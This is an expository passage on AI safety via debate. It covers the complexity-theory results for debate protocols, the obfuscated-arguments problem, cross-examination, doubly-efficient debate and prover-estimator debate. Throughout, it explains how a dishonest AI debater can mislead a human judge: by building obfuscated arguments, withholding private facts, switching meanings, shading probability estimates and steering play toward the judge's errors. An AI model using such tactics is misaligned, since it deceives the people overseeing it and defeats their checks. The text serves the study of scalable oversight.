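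However, someone has to make the debaters answer. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, found that in free-form debates the dishonest debater could often avoid answering precisely and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument, so they turned to more structured formats. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such format, cross-examination. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask whether a given proposition is true or false, and the opponent's answer then counts in the main debate.

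Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and the other points to one step as mistaken. The judge reads which step it is, then checks its claimed result against its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge inspects at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues put at around 20 for an input of a million bits. No protocol can do much better if every bit of the input matters, because the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits for an *n*-bit input.

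A judge with very little patience is therefore enough if the debaters can make and challenge large claims. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistaken step, so it does not cover obfuscated arguments.

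## The original AI debate proof and the obfuscated arguments problem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can always find a mistaken step, an assumption that dates back to the first theorem about AI debate. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of turns so that the debater with the right answer wins under optimal play. Without an opposing debater, the same judge could check only answers that came with a short proof, which would limit it to problems in NP.

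### A formula played as a debate

The proof is short because PSPACE problems already have the structure of a two-player game. Every question in the class has a polynomial-time translation into a logical formula whose variables alternate between "there is" and "for all". For example:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* ((*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ (*y* ∨ *z*) ∧ (¬*y* ∨ ¬*z*))

Alice argues that this formula is true and chooses *x* and *z*. Bob argues that it is false and chooses *y*. The last two clauses both hold only if *y* and *z* have different values.

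1. Alice sets *x* to true, which satisfies the first clause whatever Bob does.
2. Bob sets *y* to true or false.
3. Alice sets *z* to the opposite value, which satisfies the other two clauses.

The judge puts the three values into the formula, sees that every clause holds, and declares Alice the winner. If Alice had opened with *x* false, Bob could have set *y* to false and made the first clause false. The judge checks only one of the game's eight possible lines of play. With a hundred variables, the judge would still check only one line out of about 10³⁰.

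Alice needs the third turn. If she had to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*, Bob could copy her value and break one of the last two clauses. In general, each extra turn lets the debaters settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues match the levels with ways of training an AI system:

| Statements before the verdict | Question the judge can settle | Class | Comparable training method |
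|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | supervised learning, where people supply the answers |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | reinforcement learning, where people judge the answers |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂ᵖ | a two-turn game |
| *n*, a fixed number | *n* alternating choices | Σₙᵖ | an *n*-turn game |
| polynomial in the length of *q* | alternating choices throughout | PSPACE | a game that lengthens with the question |

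Long before AI debate, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), studied a theoretical computer that can split into several branches. At some steps it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. They proved that this alternating machine, running in polynomial time, decides exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can decide with polynomial memory. Irving and colleagues replaced the two kinds of branching with two trained debaters.

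One of their examples is counting the primes up to some enormous number. Alice states the total. The debaters then halve the range repeatedly, as with the row of switches, and Alice gives a count for each half until they disagree about a single number. For a limit of a hundred digits, this takes about 330 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number for primality.

### Why withholding does no harm here

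Neither debater in this proof has arguments that only they can make. The question is public and everything relevant to it can be calculated, so if Alice leaves out something that would hurt her case, Bob can work it out and state it himself. In the bridge game, by contrast, the contractor's side lost because only its opponent could produce the records office's confirmation. The designer also fits the number of turns to the question, so the honest debater doesn't run out of time the way the contractor with four girders did.

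The proof's assumptions therefore exclude the central difficulty in strategic argumentation. The proof does not cover facts that one side can keep from the other. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

In Maher's theorem, PSPACE describes how hard it is for a player to find a winning strategy, whereas in the debate theorem it describes the problems a judge can decide with the debaters' help. The debate theorem places no limit on the debaters' computation, but real debaters would have limits, and Irving and colleagues did not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They offered the theorem as an analogy, to show that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the method.

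### An error that neither debater can find

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters can then narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can check, but this requires Alice to know where the mistake is.

Debates between people showed how easily this can fail. Beth Barnes told Filan (2021) that people who knew physics stood in for the AI debaters, while the judges knew little about it. Many of the questions came from a book of short puzzles, *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. According to *Writeup*, the aim was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form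 debates were unreliable even when very able judges spent about an hour on them.

In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of the question of which of two pipes would squirt water further. She knew that without friction both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

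This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they could apparently construct one for every physics question they had been studying. In their method, the dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the wrong answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of these points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

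The evidence for this is informal. Barnes and Christiano published examples rather than win rates. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The examples show that people can make such arguments on purpose, but not how often a trained debater would make them.

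### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which makes the numbers exact. A dishonest debater defends a false claim *F* by picking a statement *A* that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Because *F* is false, the implication is false if *A* is true, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. Nobody can tell which one without knowing whether *A* is true.

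The debater then defends *A* with another uncertain statement, *B*, and defends *A* ⇒ *F* with a third, *C*. This produces four claims, and again exactly one is false:

| If the facts are | The false claim is |
|---|---|
| *A* false, *B* true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* false, *B* false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* true, *C* true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* true, *C* false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

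Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 claims with one error among them. A judge who has time to check only one claim, picked at random, will catch the dishonest debater in about one debate in 1,000. To have an even chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check about 500 claims, and for a 90% chance, about 900.

Letting the honest debater choose where to look does not help unless the debater knows where the error is. Narrowing a thousand steps down to one takes about ten choices between halves. A debater who has to guess each time will find the error with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so debate does no better than checking one step at random.

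The judge also learns little if the step turns out to be correct. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound and that one of its thousand steps is false. After one successful check, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.025%. After a hundred successful checks of different steps, it is only 52.6%.

Random checks are more likely to find an error if a wrong conclusion requires many wrong steps. With 100 errors in 1,000 steps, 22 random checks would find at least one about nine times in ten. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

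Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in MA, a steep drop from PSPACE. MA is a class close to NP in which the checker may also use random numbers. One commenter suggested making each debater write out a complete argument at the start, so that the other could quote any unsupported passage. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, which again leads to MA.

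### Why cross-examination and "I don't know" did not settle it

Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but then the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step was attacked. Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the dishonest one that has no memory of the attack. The copy does not know which meaning will be convenient, so the honest debater can make it commit to one.

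For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows proofs of exponential length. But cross-examination works by exposing inconsistency, and an obfuscated argument can be consistent, so every copy of the dishonest debater can defend every step. Asking a copy where the error is won't reveal it if the debater doesn't know.

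Perhaps the honest debater should simply be allowed to say, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." Barnes and Christiano test this idea on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but could not keep choosing the false one as the range narrows without being able to factor the number. (Strictly, the first choice is easy, because one prime factor lies below the square root and the other above it. The difficulty begins when the debaters divide the range below the square root.)

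But the dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof has a mistake in it somewhere. A judge who accepts this reply would have to reject every long argument, including the sound ones, while rejecting the reply lets the dishonest debater win with an obfuscated argument. Irving and colleagues had proposed rewarding debaters who admit ignorance, provided they can show that it is justified, but here both debaters can offer a plausible justification.

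Barnes and Christiano think a judge could avoid being misled by the RSA example. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so if an opponent cannot find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. This was harder to show in the physics debates. An expert may distrust an argument because it feels like a messy way to approach the problem, but that feeling comes from solving many similar problems and does not break down into steps.

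Barnes and Christiano also let debaters state probabilities and scored them for accuracy. This gives the honest side an edge, but judging errors can easily erase it. Suppose that one of the thousand steps is false, and that the honest debater gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.9 points over the honest one on the 999 true steps and loses 2.3 on the false one, so the honest debater wins overall only because of that one step. Now suppose that the argument is sound and the debaters swap probabilities. If the judge wrongly rejects ten of the thousand true steps, those errors give the dishonest debater an advantage of about 23 points. Barnes and Christiano found that their own honest arguments often needed a judge to be at least 99% confident about a step, which they thought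 was probably unreasonable.

Later protocols, such as the one in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, instead limit how much the honest debater has to compute.

### Hidden by one side, or from both

Withholding and obfuscation can both make an honest debater lose to an argument that has a short, decisive answer. They differ in who knows the answer, and so in what would help:

| | Withheld argument | Obfuscated error |
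|---|---|---|
| Who knows the missing answer | one debater | possibly neither |
| Making both sides disclose everything they know | solves it | does not reveal the error |
| Using two copies of one model with the same information | usually solves it | leaves both unable to find the error |
| Giving the honest debater more computing power | does not help if the facts are private | helps, if the search becomes feasible |

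Using copies is therefore a partial remedy at best, and the debaters' equal ability is an assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that expecting two equally capable models, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic, and studies proofs by a single AI system instead.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose a dishonest debater secretly multiplies two large primes and claims that the product is prime. This debater knows the factors and withholds them, and finding them may be infeasible for the honest debater. Forced disclosure would help here, but not if a third party had chosen the number and neither debater knew its factors.

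When an argument is obfuscated, computational hardness protects the dishonest debater. Both players in the turn-taking game face an NP-complete search for a legal move, but here only the honest debater has to solve a hard problem. The dishonest debater can use claims without knowing whether they are true.

### Whether the analogy fits a judge who can be persuaded

Even if the debaters could find every error, the judge might fail to recognise an error. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes rather than by whether its logic holds. They thought debate should work with good enough judges, but left open whether people are good enough.

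In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski objected that the PSPACE theorem assumes a judge who has little time but never falls for a bad argument. He imagined a person who is choosing a travelling salesman's route and approves any route the AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances, even though they could do so in polynomial time.

One such lapse can change the outcome of Alice and Bob's debate over the formula. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects the line of play in which *x* and *z* are true and *y* is false, but is right about the other seven. Bob can now win every time by setting *y* to false, even though the formula is true. If Alice has set *x* to true, her only good reply is to set *z* to true, which produces the line that the judge wrongly rejects. If she has set *x* to false, the first clause fails. Optimal play steers the debate towards the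 judge's mistakes, so a low overall error rate does not guarantee the right outcome.

Rohin Shah replied that the theorem was meant to give an intuition for how far debate could amplify a person's abilities, not to prove that debate is safe in messy situations. Demski accepted that reading but thought one could learn little from it about messier questions.

A similar dispute followed *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, in which Evan Hubinger ranked several oversight methods by the complexity class each could reach under optimal play. One commenter argued that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal debaters the theorems describe, so the theorems do not show that real debaters are safe. Another answered that complexity classes describe how work grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed limits. For example, a person can solve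 a satisfiability problem with ten clauses, even though satisfiability is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Hubinger agreed that results about optimal play might not carry over to real models, and said that debate would need other guarantees for models that do not play optimally.

The judge also needs a way to treat claims that nobody has checked. The debate about primes works only if the judge accepts Alice's enormous counts until Bob challenges them. *Writeup* tells judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so that they can accept any claim both debaters agree on. Demski, who had earlier asked for workable instructions in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), found this a strange way for a person to behave. He argued that if judges instead assess each claim on its merits, debate may only reach NP, because the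 debaters use the later turns to correct the judge's errors.

Barnes agreed with Filan that persuasive but false arguments were a real problem, but she thought people inferred too much from the poor quality of political debate, since hardly anyone had designed debates to favour the truth. She suggested banning some kinds of rhetoric, appointing monitors to look for manipulation, and letting debaters argue about whether a claim relied on a persuasive trick. She was not confident that these measures would be enough.

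Demski's own case for debate rests on the hope that every misleading argument has an honest rebuttal that the judge will accept. Shah pointed out that if honest arguments also have convincing but misleading rebuttals, nothing in the game distinguishes the two sides, and no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is the only stable strategy. Demski conceded this for sufficiently clever debaters, but still hoped that misleading rebuttals would be much harder to find than honest ones. With an obfuscated argument, the honest rebuttal is the harder one to find.

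## Doubly-efficient debate: honest play at an affordable cost

An obfuscated argument succeeds because refuting it takes far more computation than producing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that prevent this for one broad class of problems. They are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work required of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and is still more likely to win than an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge examines only one step, however long the argument is.

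The motivating example is a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage must be right. But training needs more drafts than anyone can pay lawyers to read in full.

### Human judgement as an oracle

No formula defines a good contract, so the theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step. The oracle is a function 𝒪: {0,1}ˡ → {0,1}, where *l* is the length of the question in bits. The task is a set of instructions, *M*, which may include questions for the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a plan to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement.

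When a debater queries the oracle, it predicts what a person would say, which takes only computing time. When the judge queries it, a real person answers, and only these queries count as human effort. The debaters may lie about their predictions. After training, the system runs debates without consulting people, and users trust the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw. Li and colleagues (2026) still use a yes-or-no oracle and count the queries to it.

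The black box is also the reason the theory uses a second debater. A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true statement in PSPACE, but the known method turns the computation into algebra and evaluates it with some inputs set to numbers other than 0 and 1. That doesn't work when the computation relies on human judgment, because a person can say whether a study is flawed, which gives a 0 or a 1, but can't supply a result for other numbers.

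*How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the verdict depends on all of the oracle's answers, as in the example of the lamp with many switches, a lone prover can falsify one answer, and the judge would have to check them all to find it. A second debater can point to the false one.

A single prover can be enough when a few wrong answers wouldn't change the verdict. Suppose the verdict changes only if more than 1% of the answers are false, and the prover has to commit to all of them before any are checked. Then 300 random checks would expose a false verdict about 95% of the time. This might suit a survey, but not a contract in which one misplaced comma could change the verdict.

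### A written record that the opponent can recheck

Suppose first that everyone would answer each question the same way. The protocol is then the written form of cross-examination described earlier. Alice claims the procedure ends in "yes", and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes, asking a person at most one question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how much computation honest play takes. If the procedure has *T* steps, Alice runs it once and Bob runs it once to compare, so each needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. Finding one false step among a thousand takes Bob about a thousand checks. He can't get stuck as the honest debaters did in the physics debates, because each step is either a routine calculation or a question whose human answer he can predict.

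A second version doesn't use cross-examination. The debaters repeatedly halve the computation, as they did with the row of switches, and Alice states the full contents of the computation's memory at each midpoint. The judge then has to read roughly log *T* snapshots of the memory, which is slow if the memory is large.

Writing out every step also exposes some kinds of withholding. In the caffeine review, Alice cannot drop an inconvenient study unnoticed, because the plan requires a decision about each study, which Bob can challenge. But this works only if Bob can see the same literature. In the theorem, both debaters have the same input, so it does not cover cases like the bridge game, where only one side had the decisive record.

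### One round when people disagree

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear. The main protocol therefore uses a stochastic oracle, which answers "yes" with some probability, as if someone had put the question to a randomly chosen person. Alice now claims that the procedure ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and the protocol is for questions where the probability is below 1/3 if she is wrong. There is one round for each step:

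1. Alice states the probability *p̂* that the step comes out as 1. If the step asks whether a certain study has a clear flaw, she might say 0.75.
2. The debaters draw a random number together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is at most *p̂*, Alice records a 1, and otherwise a 0. Here 0.33 is below 0.75, so she records that the study is flawed.
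4. Bob accepts the round or challenges it. If he accepts, they go on to the next step.
5. If he challenges, the debate ends there. The judge puts the question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with *p̂*. Bob wins if the gap reaches a set tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins.

If Bob never challenges a step, the last recorded step is the verdict. If he challenges a step that involves only calculation, the judge redoes the calculation without consulting anyone.

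The shared random number stops Alice from stating honest probabilities and then picking whichever outcomes suit her. The sum of the two debaters' numbers is uniformly random as long as one of them chooses at random, so the other cannot control it.

### Why small errors must not add up

Bob and the judge can only estimate probabilities, so they have to let small errors pass. Alice could exploit this by shading every estimate slightly in her favour. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, which limits how much such errors can change the result. Write 𝒪′ for any other oracle, such as a slightly different population of people. For every input *x*,

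|P[*M* says yes with 𝒪] − P[*M* says yes with 𝒪′]| < *K* × (the largest difference between 𝒪 and 𝒪′ on any question).

Three examples show how much *K* can vary:

- A procedure that asks one person one question and reports the answer has a *K* of about 1.
- A procedure that asks about 1,000 switches and reports whether an odd number are up has a *K* in the hundreds. If every switch is certainly down, the answer is certainly "no". If each has a 0.1% chance of being up, the answer is "yes" 43% of the time.
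- A majority vote among 1,001 people has a *K* of a little over 2 if nine in ten people would vote "yes". If opinion is evenly split, *K* is about 25, because a small shift in opinion can easily change the winner.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. An honest Bob challenges when Alice's estimate differs from his own by at least 1/(2*d*), and the judge's tolerance is 1/(4*d*). The proof shows that a record which survives Bob's scrutiny almost always looks like an honest run with a slightly different population, whose answers differ from the real ones by less than 1/*d* on every question. Alice's shading therefore moves the final probability by at most *K*/*d*, or 1/150, even if she shades every estimate.

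The proof guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, after allowing for bad luck in the sampling. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to 99%.

### Twenty million answers to one question

When Bob challenges a step that depends on human judgement, the judge collects *r* = 192*d*² ln 100 answers. For *K* = 1:

- *d* = 150, so *d*² = 22,500.
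- ln 100 ≈ 4.605.
- *r* = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge needs this many answers because the tolerance is 1/600. If Alice says that 75% of people would call the study flawed, the judge has to tell 75% from 75.2%. The number of answers rises with the square of *K*, so *K* = 2 requires about 80 million, and the evenly split vote requires more than 12 billion.

The number of human answers in the theorem is constant in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the procedure. But the judge could more simply run the procedure once with real people answering every question, which takes at most *T* answers and gives the right verdict more than two thirds of the time. With the published constants and *K* = 1, a debate that ends in a challenge therefore saves human effort only if the procedure contains more than about 20 million questions for people.

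Brown-Cohen and colleagues state more generally that the protocol yields real savings when *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. An evenly split majority vote has a *K* of about 0.8√*T*, so the theorem does not guarantee savings for that procedure at any length.

The 19.9 million figure is partly due to a loose step in the proof. A sharper standard inequality would reduce it to about 3.3 million without changing the protocol. The rest is due to the tolerance, since even an ideal survey needs about two million answers to measure an evenly split opinion that precisely.

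The honest debaters must be even more precise, because they estimate every step. Under the published formula, a procedure of 1,000 steps with *K* = 1 requires each debater to simulate about 50 million answers per step, or 50 billion in all. The work is polynomial, as the theorem guarantees, but there is a lot of it for a 1,000-step review. A debater that could state its predicted probabilities directly would not need to sample, but the theorem does not assume that debaters can do this.

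*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that the protocol is correct. The proof differs from the paper in some details, including the constants, and the paper includes the advice "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". The formal proof leaves out memory use and counts only oracle queries as time.

### What the debaters have to write down

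The protocol works only if Alice can write out the whole procedure in steps that a person could check. This rules out debates about exponentially long computations, which the original theorem allows. For example, Alice could not debate the number of primes below a hundred-digit limit by testing each candidate in turn, because the record would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

Much shorter arguments can also be too long to check in full. Suppose an AI system reaches a conclusion in 1,000 steps, but a person would need another 1,000 steps to follow each one. The fully expanded argument has a million steps, and a third level of detail would bring it to a billion. A recursive debate would expand only the disputed step at each level, for a total of about 3,000 steps. But it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, because Bob may not know which step to expand.

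*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of recursion as a significant sacrifice. Its example is an AI system that submits a large change to a piece of software. Under the doubly-efficient protocol, the system would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. A human-checkable version of an AI system's reasoning may well exist in principle but be far too long to produce.

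The protocol also extends to problems where Alice has to propose a solution. A researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning but not supply a plan for finding out. Alice then writes the plan and a justification for it, and the debate covers both the justification and the plan's execution. However, the theorem's count of Alice's work excludes finding the solution. If the solution were a legal move in the strategic argumentation game, for example, Alice would still face the NP-complete task of finding it.

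The theorem also takes the oracle's answers as the standard of truth. If most people would overlook a flaw in a study, the honest debater has to predict that, and the debate reproduces their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle judges who answer some questions wrongly and debaters who can predict human answers only approximately. Holland and colleagues point out that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true arguments to show.

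### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, the 2026 paper on judges who check a single step of a long computation, measures a different quantity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call debate query complexity. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. The count includes the bits inspected in both the input and the debate, but not the full length of the debate, which can be very long.

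Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) },

where DQC(*f*) is the debate query complexity of the yes-or-no problem *f*, and *n* is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an extra allowance: for each input length, the program may receive one fixed piece of advice of polynomial length. In other words, the problems that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge are exactly those it can settle with a judge who reads a logarithmic number of bits.

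To prove that logarithmic reading is enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the judge's own work a subject of debate. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the steps the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob challenges one of them. If the judge's work amounts to *m* elementary logical operations, the earlier bound for computations means the judge has to read at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at a polynomial number of places, so a table of polynomial length can describe everything the judge might do.

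The figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input applies when the judge's work takes about as many operations as the input has bits. With a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits. If the work grows with the cube of the input length, it takes 10¹⁸ operations and the judge reads about 63 bits, which is still very little. Letting the judge choose at random where to look hardly helps. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

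An older theorem seems to do better, but it doesn't count the judge's reading of the input. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes a proof by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor that a randomised judge can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The judge may also read the whole input, and an overseer whose input is a million-line program would have to count that reading too.

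Debate query complexity counts bits, while doubly-efficient debate counts human judgements, so the two totals are not comparable. A bit might record the result of one logical operation, but a human judgement might require reading a study's methods section. The 2026 theorem also has no human oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how adding one would change the count.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which matters less for a computation they could run themselves. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, no known method lets a debater with limited computing power play the honest side, however few bits the judge reads. It is an open question whether the judge can still manage by reading only logarithmically many bits when the debaters' computing power is limited.

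## Debate protocols for claims that survive small errors

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. Two later protocols keep recursion but no longer require Bob to find the error. They work only for arguments whose conclusions would still hold if some of their parts contained mistakes.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the first of these prover-estimator debate. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

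1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, and an agreed rule determines how their answers settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, which may depend on the answers already drawn for earlier ones. Random draws turn these probabilities into answers, and the rule combines them into a yes or a no for the claim.
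5. If this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses the difference.
6. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 5 on it. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces the random draws.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. Alice chooses which subclaim to examine next, because she has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. In earlier recursive debates, the opponent made this choice.

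Alice again claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two unknown primes. She divides the numbers below its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten sub-claims is false, but not which. So he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim individually then has a 90% probability of being true. His estimates are consistent because in every draw one sub-claim is false and so is the main claim.

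If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't gain on average. If she picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a person checks it, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function, who expects bugs but can't say where they are.

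### The same odds against a sound argument

But Bob can give the same reply when Alice is right. Suppose the number is prime and all ten sub-claims are true. Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim, but only by 10 about any sub-claim that Alice can pick. If she splits that one into ten more, he can do the same again and be wrong by only 1 point. To make such small errors worth exposing, the stakes would have to grow at least tenfold per level, leaving only a tiny reward for answering the original question correctly.

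Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use stable splits. In the version in their appendix, a split is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's probability by at most ε from its true value changes the main claim's probability by at most ρε. The split into ten ranges has ρ = 10.

Now suppose that a claim stands if at least two of three papers support it, and that all three do. Bob can say there is a 15% chance that two of the papers fail, with each pair equally likely. Each paper then fails with probability 10%, so the error grows only by a factor of 1.5, from 10% for each paper to 15% for the claim.

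The definition in the main text instead limits Bob's error on each sub-claim to ε after every possible run of earlier answers, and requires the main claim to move by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1 (the theorem uses 1/2). Bob then cannot make failures cluster. If each paper fails with probability at most 10% whatever happened to the others, two or more fail at most 2.8% of the time, which is within the 5% limit. An argument can satisfy one definition but not the other, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues present them as equivalent.

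### What the theorem guarantees

For a debate with *d* levels, the appendix gives two bounds on Alice's expected reward:

- If Alice answers truthfully, can answer every sub-claim and uses ρ-stable splits, she receives at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward below *P*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

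With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice gets at least 1/256. An Alice who is right about 90% of questions gets at most 0.9/256 plus the margin, so honesty pays if η is well below 0.0004. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if nearly all questions have suitable splits, Alice answers more than 1 − 4ε of them correctly in equilibrium. (The proof in the appendix ends with 1 − 5ε.)

Only the first bound depends on stability. Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting even if her split is unstable and her sub-claims are intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

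The second bound is an average over many questions, so Alice may still gain by lying about a particular one. It also allows Bob's strategy to depend on Alice's, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. So a Bob who does well against one Alice may do badly against another.

The proof constructs Bob's reply by repeatedly finding a way Alice could distinguish his probabilities from the truth and correcting those probabilities. Each correction uses the right answers, which may take exponential computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of the protocol, but the models did not reach truthful play. Bob's size also grows with 2²𐞥, where *q* is the number of sub-claims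 in a split. For 99 sub-claims this factor is about 4 × 10⁵⁹, so the number of sub-claims in a split has to be small.

Bob also needs to know what Alice knows, because otherwise she can defeat his estimator by withholding knowledge. If Alice had secretly multiplied the two primes, she could always pick a range without a factor, claim that 90% was too low, and gain 0.1. The theorem allows Bob to consult Alice's strategy, so he could notice which ranges she avoids. When a reader raised this problem, Irving suggested using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context.

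### Measuring what a claim rests on

In October 2026 Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a random spot check. Each level works as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into *q* sub-claims and answers each one. Under an agreed rule, her answers must lead to the conclusion she has claimed.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive that conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
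3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate moves down to it.

After *d* levels, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's. Bob never has to judge whether a sub-claim is true.

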